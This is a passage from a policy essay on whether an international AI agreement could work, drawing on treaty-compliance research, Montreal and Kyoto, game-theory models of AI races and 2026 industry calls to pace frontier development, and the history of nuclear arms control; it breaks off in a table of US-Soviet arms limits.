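If most failures are of this kind, punishment is a poor remedy. A government with too few factory inspectors needs money and training, and sanctions would leave it with less of both. Sanctions are also expensive for the countries that impose them, and governments apply them unevenly. *International Environmental Treaty Enforcement* (2006) quotes the Chayeses' later judgement that trying to put deterrent sanctions into treaties is "largely a waste of time". The Chayeses preferred clearer rules, regular reporting, persuasion and practical help, an approach that became known as the managerial school.

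*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, warns that the treaties states keep are mostly ones that require little change in their behavior. Such treaties need little enforcement because a state gains little by breaking them. The further a treaty moves states from what they would otherwise do, the more they can gain by cheating, and the larger the penalty needed to deter them. The penalty need not be written into the treaty. The paper argues that fear of the other side's response helped keep some American and Soviet arms agreements in force.

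Both accounts could be true of the same AI treaty. A country that failed to report an incident because it had no staff who understood the systems would need the kind of help the Chayeses describe, such as training courses. That help would not stop a government from knowingly letting its leading developer secretly train a forbidden model.

Evidence on voluntary promises gives some support to Downs and his colleagues. In a laboratory experiment by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, described in *Beyond Pledge and Review*, reviewing voluntary pledges affected how much people promised but often did not lead to matching contributions. In 2010, the World Health Organization adopted a voluntary code to discourage rich countries from recruiting health workers from countries with too few. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* reports that four years later, most informants in four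 high-income countries said the code had led to no significant change in policy or regulation. Most informants in an earlier study, eleven months after the code's adoption, had said the same. The G7's voluntary code for AI developers has the same weakness, although the number of companies it needs to influence is much smaller.

### Montreal and Kyoto

Treaties in the same field can have very different results. DiMento (2003) summarised both favourable and unfavourable overall verdicts in his assessment of international environmental law. The most famous contrast is between the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which was meant to limit greenhouse gases.

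| | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Every UN member | 192 parties, but only industrialised countries had binding targets. The United States never ratified and Canada left. |
| Required cuts | Half of the main ozone-destroying chemicals at first, later a complete phase-out | An average of 5 per cent below 1990 levels in 2008–2012 |
| Result | About 99 per cent of the controlled chemicals phased out | Remaining members met their targets, but world carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by roughly half from 1990 to 2012 |
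| Trade with outsiders | Banned for the chemicals and for some products containing them | Unrestricted |
| Substitutes | Available within a few years for most uses | Costly, with fossil fuels supplying about four-fifths of the world's energy |
| Cost of leaving | Loss of that trade with every member | Mostly reputation |

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals covered by the Montreal Protocol, were useful in refrigerators and aerosol cans but not essential to either. DuPont, the largest producer, dropped its opposition to international limits in 1986 and could expect to profit from selling replacements. The United States also had a strong interest in acting. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that, even if no other country acted, cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits worth about $1.4 trillion, mostly through fewer deaths from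 skin cancer.

This makes it harder to say how much the treaty achieved. The United States had already banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978, and it would probably have made further cuts without the protocol. The treaty's effect was probably larger in developing countries, where use was growing. They received ten extra years to comply and money from a dedicated fund to change their factories. If they had stayed out, they would have lost access to the chemicals and some of their export markets.

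Both treaties allowed a country to leave on a year's notice after an initial period, but the consequences of leaving differed. When Canada announced its withdrawal from Kyoto in 2011, its emissions were far above its target, and its government said that staying would mean spending about 14 billion Canadian dollars on emission credits. Canada lost no trade by leaving. Under Kyoto's penalty, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, with 30 per cent added. But a country could avoid this by refusing a target for that period, and Japan, Russia and New Zealand all declined to take one.

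Compliance with Kyoto was also excellent, but the treaty's effect was weak. Together, the countries that kept their targets cut their emissions by more than 20 per cent, several times what the treaty required. Much of the fall came from the collapse of industry in the former Soviet bloc in the 1990s, as it had for sulphur dioxide. Some countries met their targets only by buying credits from others.

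In 1995 Russia admitted that it could not stop producing CFCs by the 1996 deadline. The other parties restricted its CFC exports, and foreign donors helped pay to close its factories, which stopped production by the end of 2000. In their dispute over compliance, the Chayeses could cite the donors' money and Downs could cite the export limits, but nobody can say whether either would have been enough alone.

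The Montreal Protocol had the kind of side effect that Young worried about. Many users replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments had to agree in 2016 to reduce those as well.

### Would an AI agreement have these advantages?

Trade treaties and the Montreal Protocol suggest that an agreement works better when its members gain something that outsiders can't have. It also helps if complying is affordable, poorer members receive help, and some powerful companies stand to profit. These features overlap with three that Hoffman and a colleague identified earlier: incentives that match the parties' own interests, institutions that promote compliance or penalise breaches, and groups with the resources to push for action. The study of the health worker code uses those three to explain why the code failed. However,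 Montreal and Kyoto differed in all these respects, so comparing them can't show which mattered most.

An AI agreement would have some of these advantages. Only a few governments would have to agree for it to cover most frontier developers, and those governments control chips and markets that other countries want. But the United States already denies China its most advanced chips because the two are rivals, and threatening to cut a country off has little effect if it expects to be cut off anyway.

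The lack of a substitute for the most capable AI could be a bigger obstacle. Companies could still sell refrigerators after giving up CFCs, but a government that gave up this AI would lose the capabilities it wanted. A narrower rule would be closer to the Montreal Protocol. For example, developers could probably remove a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon and keep most of its commercial value.

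None of this is enough to estimate reliably how likely an AI agreement is to work. The 53 treaties in Hoffman's review were those with usable data, so they are not a random sample. Few of them are security treaties, and the usual subjects of these studies, such as tariffs and vaccination rates, change far more slowly than AI.

Even a good record in a closely related field can mislead. The Kyoto negotiators knew that the Montreal Protocol had succeeded and copied its general approach, a broad convention followed by a protocol with binding cuts. But governments chose to leave out a ban on trade with countries that had not joined, although such a ban would have been much harder to agree on for carbon, which is emitted in making almost everything that countries trade.

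## Why does the outcome depend on what many parties choose together?

The Kyoto negotiators left out a trade ban, which changed what every country stood to gain by staying outside the treaty. On the conditional view, decisions like this determine whether an agreement works. The main argument for this view comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In some games, two countries can end up in either an agreement or a race, even if their interests and technology stay the same, depending on what each expects the other to do. The payoffs in the examples are illustrative because nobody has measured what restraint in AI is worth to a government.

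### When restraint depends on confidence

Suppose two countries each choose between restraint, such as holding back frontier models until they pass safety tests, and racing. A country that restrains alone gets nothing, because it falls behind and still faces the danger from its rival's untested systems. Each country's payoffs are:

| | Other country restrains | Other country races |
|---|---|---|
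| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. Each country does better to restrain itself if the other does (4 rather than 3), and to race if the other races (2 rather than 0). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither country gains by changing its choice alone.

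Let p be the chance that the other country shows restraint. Restraint earns 4p on average, and racing earns 3p + 2(1 − p), which is 2 + p. Restraint is the better choice only if 4p is greater than 2 + p, so p must be more than two thirds. A government that puts the chance at 60 per cent should race, even though it would prefer mutual restraint. Its rival is making the same calculation, so each may race merely because it expects the other to doubt that it will show restraint.

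Someone who knew everything about the chips, the models and both countries' interests still couldn't predict the outcome. The pessimist and the optimist could each be accurately describing one of the two equilibria.

Talks between the two governments may not be enough to solve the problem, as the game theorist Robert Aumann explained in 1990. A country that intends to race still wants the other to restrain itself, because it then gets 3 instead of 2. A country would therefore promise restraint whether or not it intended to race, so its promise is weak evidence of its plans. Actions that would set back a country secretly planning to race are better evidence.

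### When racing alone pays more

If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better whatever the other country does (5 against 4 if it restrains, 2 against 0 if it races). Confidence in the other country's restraint no longer helps, because even a country certain of it would race. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by restraining.

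That is the result if the two countries play once. Suppose instead that they choose again every three months, and that each holds back until it catches the other racing, then races forever. The result now depends on the discount factor, d, the weight a country gives to a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. This weight is low if leaders are impatient or think the game may soon end.

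Permanent restraint is worth 4/(1 − d). A party that cheats gets 5 once and 2 in every later round, which is worth 5 + 2d/(1 − d). Restraint is at least as good if d is 1/3 or more, which is a fairly low threshold.

But this assumes the victim finds out about the cheating after one round. If detection takes k rounds, the cheat collects 5 in each of them, and restraint holds only if dᵏ (d to the power k) is at least 1/3.

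| Rounds to detect cheating | Time, at three months a round | Smallest d that sustains restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 months | 0.33 |
| 2 | 6 months | 0.58 |
| 4 | 1 year | 0.76 |
| 12 | 3 years | 0.91 |

Anything that shortens detection, such as inspection, therefore makes restraint possible between less patient governments.

Even patient governments may fail to cooperate, because racing in every round is also an equilibrium. Choosing between "restrain until the other cheats" and "always race" is an assurance game again. If d is 0.9 and detection takes one round, restraint is the better choice when the other side has more than about an 11 per cent chance of restraining too. If detection takes four rounds, that threshold rises to about 42 per cent. Repetition therefore makes expectations matter again, and quick detection reduces how much trust the two sides need.

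All of this assumes that the victim can retaliate. A decisive lead, one so large that the rival can no longer catch up or retaliate, would end the repetition. Let q be the chance that a cheat has gained such a lead by the time its rival finds out, and suppose it then keeps the payoff of 5 for good. Restraint now requires dᵏ(1 − q) to be at least 1/3. With d at 0.9 and detection after four rounds, the agreement breaks down once q passes about 49 per cent. If q is above two thirds, it breaks down however patient the parties are.

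It is unclear how likely a decisive lead in AI is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that AI's growing ability to build its successors has made progress drastically faster since about the summer. If that continues, a small lead could grow into a decisive one. So far, though, rivals have followed closely. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work.

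### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which the first team to finish wins everything. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.

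The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 1 − e if a rival's does, where e is "enmity". At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, while at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster with n teams is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. With μ at 1, the formula gives:

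| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Enmity 0.5 | 0% | 60% |

Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger, and having fewer teams usually does too. But more teams can be safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is unlikely to win when there are many teams.

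Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information tends to make the race more dangerous. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ at 2, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows any team's capability. It is 33 per cent if each team knows its own, and 42 per cent if everyone knows everyone's. In the last case, a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay in front. (With low enmity and a low μ, full information can be safer than private information, but ignorance is never worse than either.)

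This can be reconciled with the assurance game, where governments need to know more about each other, because the two models involve different kinds of information. In the assurance game each side wants to know whether its rival is showing restraint, while the race model concerns how capable the rival is. An inspector could in principle confirm that a developer had run its safety tests without revealing how good its model was. In practice the two kinds of information may be hard to separate, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can interfere with building trust.

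The percentages are not forecasts, because the model has a single race with a single winner, and the teams can't punish cheating or sign an agreement. The model also accounts only for winning and disaster, so the case for merging teams leaves out the risk of concentrating power. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, says that competition helps prevent such a concentration.

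### What would make restraint easier

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) names five factors that favour cooperation between developers. The first, high trust, raises p in the assurance game, which is each side's confidence that the other will cooperate. The other four correspond to the game's four payoffs, and changing any payoff by one point in favour of cooperation lowers the confidence each side needs from two thirds to one half.

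| Factor | What it means | Change in payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Mutual restraint is worth more | 4 to 5 |
| Low exposure | Restraining alone costs less | 0 to 1 |
| Low advantage | Racing alone gains less | 3 to 2 |
| Shared downside | Mutual racing is worse | 2 to 1 |

The last row quantifies the optimist's argument that the more dangerous a race looks to both sides, the less they need to trust each other before restraint makes sense. But if only one side sees the danger, the other still needs as much trust as before.

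Askell and her co-authors also warn against an unwarranted focus on relative gains, meaning how well a country does compared with its rival. Even a little of this focus can ruin the assurance game. Suppose each government subtracts a quarter of its rival's payoff from its own. Mutual restraint is then worth 4 − 1 = 3 to each, and racing alone is also worth 3, because the rival gets nothing. If they subtract more than a quarter, racing is better whatever the other side does, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Two governments could therefore agree completely about the dangers of AI and still race because each cares a little too much about staying ahead.

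### Treaties that enforce themselves

With more than two countries, another problem is that some may rely on the others to show restraint. No court can force a sovereign state to stay in a treaty, so the economist Scott Barrett asked in 1994 which treaties could survive on self-interest alone. In such a treaty, called self-enforcing, no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

A simplified version of his model shows why such treaties often stay small. Suppose there are ten countries. Each country that restrains itself loses 10, but its restraint also gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 3. A country that restrains itself alone has a net loss of 7. If three countries do so, they lose 1 each, but if four do, they gain 2 each.

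A treaty among four parties would hold, because if one left, the other three would abandon the treaty and the one that left would lose its gain of 2. A treaty among five would not hold, because each member gains 5 but would gain 12 by leaving while the other four carried on. The treaty therefore stops at four members, although each party would gain 20 if all ten joined.

Higher stakes don't draw more countries into the treaty. If each country's restraint were worth 6 to every country, two members would be enough to make the treaty worthwhile, and a third country would do better by staying out. In Barrett's more general model, too, treaties with many members tend to be self-enforcing only when full cooperation would add little.

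One remedy he studied is a minimum-participation clause, under which a treaty takes effect only when enough countries have ratified it. If the treaty in the example needs all ten, it can't take effect while any country stays out, so each country must choose between gaining 20 by joining and 0 by staying out. Signing is also safe, because no country has to show restraint until all ten have joined. But the threat to abandon the treaty if one country stays out may not be credible. If nine countries had signed, they would gain 17 each by going ahead without the tenth, so the tenth could reasonably expect them to drop the requirement.

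Which countries count towards the minimum also matters. The Montreal Protocol needed ratification by countries that accounted for at least two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled, so early members knew that most of the large users had joined. The Council of Europe's AI treaty needs only five ratifications, none of which has to come from the United States or China, so its entry into force would not assure either country that the other had joined.

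An agreement limited to the two leaders would avoid much of the free-rider problem Barrett describes, because if either left, the agreement would collapse and the one that left would soon lose the benefit of the other's restraint. But if developers elsewhere caught up while the two leaders held back, those developers would be free riders, and the treaty would need more members. A participation clause also applies only to joining, so it would not stop a member from signing and then secretly racing.

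### Who can change the game

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which likewise describes intense competitive pressure on companies and countries not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research across the whole frontier. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed. By the day after publication, the signatories included more than 1,200 workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta (Nolan, 2026).

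Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) treats this as a prisoner's dilemma, but an assurance game fits the letter at least as well. The two games differ in whether a company would still want to race if it knew that all its rivals had slowed down. The letter doesn't show which game the companies are in, because a company in either one would like its rivals to slow down.

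If it is an assurance game, a public letter could help. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In an earlier letter about pressure from the US Department of War, quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, Google and OpenAI employees argued that officials were trying to divide the companies, and that this would work only "if none of us know where the others stand".

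Researchers can also change how much companies gain from restraint, because companies compete to hire them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic sets this example by building ever more powerful AI, which pushes its rivals to race. Both effects could be real, and it is hard to tell which is larger.

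In September, the companies went further. Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would also accept outside evaluators. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

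By Aumann's reasoning, accepting evaluators is better evidence of a company's intentions than expressing agreement, since a company that planned to cheat would not want evaluators on site. Delaying training is also evidence. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026). The delay is partial, since smaller-scale research has continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Amodei thinks that only a law can ensure widespread compliance.

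OpenAI's safety rules explain why he might think so. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* points out that in 2025 the company added a provision that it might relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. A player in an assurance game would behave this way, and it means that one careless company could lower standards at a more careful one.

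Some critics doubt that the parties want the same thing. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is currently winning the race it proposes to slow. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, may be sincere, but a slowdown that preserved everyone's position would suit the leader best, and a company in third place would have less reason to accept it.

China has a stronger version of this complaint. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to combine pacing with limits on the chips and chipmaking equipment that China can buy. China could see mutual restraint on those terms as keeping it permanently in second place. Suppose mutual restraint were worth only 2.5 to China, while racing alone was still worth 3. China would then race no matter what the United States did, and the United States, expecting this, would race too.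 One side with such payoffs is enough to rule out the good equilibrium.

The first official reactions were negative. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese response called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". But within weeks the two governments had agreed on an incident channel, and in November Trump was talking about joint guardrails. Neither change commits anyone to slowing down, but they suggest that a government's first reaction is a poor guide to what it will eventually accept.

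Governments have the most power over the payoffs. They can fine a company that races, which reduces the gain from racing alone. They can also make it lawful for competitors to slow down together, which competition law may otherwise forbid. A government might lose less from restraint than it expects. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies held their models back for longer before release, Chinese developers would have less to learn from, so the American lead might survive. If restraining alone left the United States no worse off than a mutual race (a payoff of 2 instead of 0), it should restrain without waiting for China. Whether restraint would work this way depends on how heavily Chinese developers rely on American models, and a long American slowdown would be the first real test.

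Chip suppliers could make racing harder. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them. If these companies cut off a developer that broke an agreement, the developer would struggle to train a larger model. But the companies earn more when everyone races, so they would probably do this only if governments required it.

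Voters can change governments' incentives. About two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, according to 80,000 Hours, so a politician who backed restraint might win votes. However, Axios reports that roughly 40 per cent of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI, so many of the same voters could lose savings in a slowdown. Chinese citizens have no comparable vote, so public pressure is likely to affect Washington more than Beijing.

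### Do governments behave like these players?

In some ways, states behave like players in a repeated game. The political scientist James Morrow, in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), found that warring states tended to match each other's conduct, and did so more closely when both had ratified the relevant treaty. Governments retaliate over tariffs in a similar way.

Cheating where detection is slow also fits the theory. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its weapons programme, and Western governments had no insider's account of the scale until a scientist defected in 1989. American behaviour fits the theory less well. The United States had renounced biological weapons on its own in 1969, and it did not restart its programme when it learned of the Soviet one. It was not really in a race, because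 its leaders had concluded that these weapons were of little military use to them, a view few governments would take of AI.

Governments also differ from the players in the games because their leaders and preferences change. A new administration can drop what the last one set up, as happened with the Geneva channel. A president with two years left in office may care little about a payoff ten years away, which makes d smaller than the country's long-term interests would suggest.

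Real governments also make mistakes, so a government that never forgives does well only if it can tell cheating from accidents. If each three-month round carries a 5 per cent chance that an accident looks like a violation, the agreement would last only 20 rounds on average, or five years, even if nobody ever cheated. Incidents like the Hugging Face break-in make this a serious concern for AI. More forgiving strategies last longer, but they also let a real cheat get away with more.

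The most direct tests of these games use volunteers, whose behavior is at best a rough guide to how governments behave. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) ran an assurance game with many players in which the least cooperative member set the result for everyone. Groups of 14 to 16 people soon reached the worst outcome, while most pairs that stayed together reached the best one. This is consistent with treaties having larger effects when small groups negotiate them.

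In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) asked groups of ten to contribute money to avert a shared loss. When players knew exactly how much the group had to contribute, most groups avoided the loss. When they knew only a range, nearly all groups failed, because each player could hope that a little less would still be enough. Governments deciding about AI don't know how much restraint would prevent a catastrophe, or whether one would happen without it. If the experiment is any guide, research that estimated more precisely how much restraint is needed could help cooperation more than further warnings of great danger.

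## What did nuclear arms control achieve?

Arms control means agreed limits on the number, type, testing, spread or use of weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over nuclear arms for most of the 45 years between the Second World War and the Soviet collapse, while preparing to fight each other. The first and boldest plan failed, and the two countries built tens of thousands of warheads. Yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people expected in the 1960s, and the world's stock of warheads has fallen by more than 80 per cent from its peak. Treaties contributed to both results, though they probably did more to limit the spread of nuclear weapons than to reduce the number of warheads.

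### The plan of 1946

At the start of 1946, only the United States had atomic bombs. The State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal how the world could control atomic energy, and most of the answer came from consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, explain that the consultants thought inspections would not be enough. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and carry out every activity that could lead to a bomb. Countries could still run power stations. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in the plan's last stage.

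President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch rewrote parts of it. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-proposal.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of Soviet raw materials | A ban on atomic weapons |
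| American bombs | The United States gives them up in the final stage | The United States destroys them within three months |
| Control | An international authority runs dangerous facilities and licenses or inspects the rest | Two UN committees report to the Security Council |
| Punishment | Swift, and possibly an atomic attack | Each country applies its own laws |
| Security Council veto | None on atomic matters | Applies to everything |

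Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the United States could learn what the Soviet Union had, then abandon the plan and keep its bombs. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets held only two cards, the secrecy of their research and of their uranium supplies, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would disarm within months and have little way to know whether the Soviet Union was building its own bomb.

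When the commission voted in December, ten members supported the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it would have happened even with fewer causes. Stalin had committed himself to a Soviet bomb and did not want foreign inspectors in his country. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb. Many American officials saw no hurry because they expected their monopoly to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked both the industry and the high-grade uranium to build a bomb, but it tested one in August 1949.

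Policymakers also made plenty of blunders. Baruch spent months fighting over the veto, although a veto could not have stopped countries from going to war over a serious violation. But Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have saved the plan. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or a much milder rivalry in Europe and Asia.

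This is a single case, and historians know much less about the Soviet side. It does show that a government can officially offer to give up a decisive weapon, which would have sounded absurd a few years earlier. But by the middle of 1946 the offer was not very sincere, and both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

### Cuba and the test ban

The next serious agreement had a much narrower aim. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war. Within ten months they set up a hotline between their capitals and, with Britain, signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

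The United States and the Soviet Union had been discussing a ban on all nuclear tests since 1958. They disagreed over how to verify it, because an underground explosion can look like a small earthquake. President John F. Kennedy's negotiators wanted at least seven inspections of suspicious tremors a year, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered no more than three. The two countries solved the problem by leaving underground tests out of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned only tests that each side could detect with its own instruments.

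The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty was more successful at reducing radioactive fallout than at slowing the arms race. Fallout dropped sharply, even though France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. But the arms race hardly slowed, and about two thirds of all American nuclear tests took place after the treaty, nearly all of them underground.

### The bargain against proliferation

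In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be 10 by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 unless efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons succeeded. China became the fifth in 1964.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It let the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons, which they had all tested before 1967. The other members promised never to acquire any. In return, they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five would pursue disarmament. *Is the NPT unraveling?* explains that few people in the 1960s expected the other members to accept this inequality indefinitely without such a promise. The members made the treaty permanent in 1995, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Grand Nuclear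 Bargain* (2000).

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which grew out of President Dwight Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" proposal, checks that treaty members without nuclear weapons keep their promise not to build them. Each of these countries declares its nuclear material. Inspectors then count it, compare it with the records, take samples, and leave seals and cameras behind, so that they can detect missing material before anyone turns it into a bomb. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as potentially enough for a bomb. If the figures don't add up, the agency's board can refer the country to the UN Security Council, but the IAEA can't impose penalties itself.

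India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are now the only countries besides the original five with nuclear weapons. The first three never joined the treaty. South Africa built six bombs but dismantled them before joining in 1991. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had thousands of Soviet warheads on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up, and had sent them all to Russia by the end of 1996. Countries including Sweden, South Korea, Taiwan, Argentina, Brazil and Libya abandoned a weapons programme or work that might have led to one.

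Judged against Kennedy's forecast, the treaty looks very successful. If 20 countries would have had nuclear weapons without it, and the best possible result was to stop at the five that had them in 1968, then today's nine give an effectiveness score of (20 − 9) ÷ (20 − 5), or 0.73. If only 12 countries would have had them, the score falls to 0.43. Kennedy's forecast is a poor baseline because he was trying to persuade people to act.

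### How much did the treaty cause?

Many countries had other reasons not to build nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan relied on American protection, so a bomb of their own would have added less to their security and might have lost them their ally. Sweden concluded that a small arsenal would take too much money from its conventional forces and might make the country a target. A few countries may have wanted a bomb but lacked the skills or materials to build one.

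These reasons are hard to separate from the treaty. In the early 1970s South Korea began a weapons programme and arranged to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium. The United States pressed South Korea to ratify the NPT, which it did in 1975, and warned that buying the plant would put their alliance at risk. South Korea cancelled the purchase in 1976. The American threat probably mattered most, but the treaty gave the United States a standard to apply and gave South Korea a way to show that it had stopped.

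The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to isolate the treaty's effect statistically in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). The main difficulty is again selection. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes two kinds of member besides the countries that never wanted a bomb. Some wanted a bomb but joined reluctantly, under pressure or to get nuclear technology. Others later had a new government that wanted a bomb and regretted its predecessor's signature. The treaty could restrain both, but outsiders can't reliably tell them from the willing members, because a government that wants a bomb has every reason to hide it.

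Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, given its circumstances. They used these estimates to match countries inside the treaty in a given year with very similar countries outside it, and compared how often each group sought nuclear weapons. The estimated chance that a country pursued them in any one year was 6.65 per cent outside the treaty and 1.14 per cent inside it.

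That is a large effect, and CSIS considers it the most credible statistical answer so far. An unmeasured factor could still overturn the finding, but it would have to be a strong one. Of 13 quantitative studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Reclassifying a handful of cases can change a study's result because so few countries have sought a bomb.

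The comparison could also understate the treaty's effect. A country outside the treaty may have felt safe without a bomb because its neighbours had joined, and the study would count that country as evidence that the treaty was unnecessary. On balance, the NPT probably prevented some countries from building nuclear weapons, though nobody knows how many.

### Those who cheated

CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* states that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. Two members came close, which shows how much this record depends on where inspectors can look.

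Iraq joined the NPT at the start and accepted regular inspections. The inspectors mostly visited the sites Iraq had declared, while it ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere, partly in other buildings at a research centre they inspected. The outside world learned the programme's true size only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. In response, the IAEA drew up an additional protocol in 1997 that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places. Most members have accepted it, but it is voluntary.

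North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors check its declaration until 1992. They soon found signs that it had extracted more plutonium than it admitted. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production in 1994, but collapsed in 2002 after Washington accused it of enriching uranium in secret. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. No other country has ever left the treaty. The inspectors detected the problem early, and other governments had years of warning. But those governments found no penalty or reward that would persuade North Korea to stop, partly because a war would have exposed millions of people in Seoul to its artillery.

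The Soviet Union's breach of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention nearly came to light in 1979, when anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, while Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Outsiders had no right to inspect the site, under the convention or otherwise. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992. A member of the convention that suspects a violation can ask the Security Council to investigate, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. This makes Baruch's worry about the veto look more reasonable, because even though countries can respond to a proven violation despite a veto, a veto can block the investigation that would prove it.

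### Limits on the largest arsenals

The United States and the Soviet Union had fewer than 20 bombs between them in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959, according to figures that Zaidi and Dafoe cite. The two countries began to accept limits on their arsenals only in 1972.

| Agreement | Main limit | How each side checked | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | Froze the number of long-range missile launchers | Satellites | Expired in 1977 |
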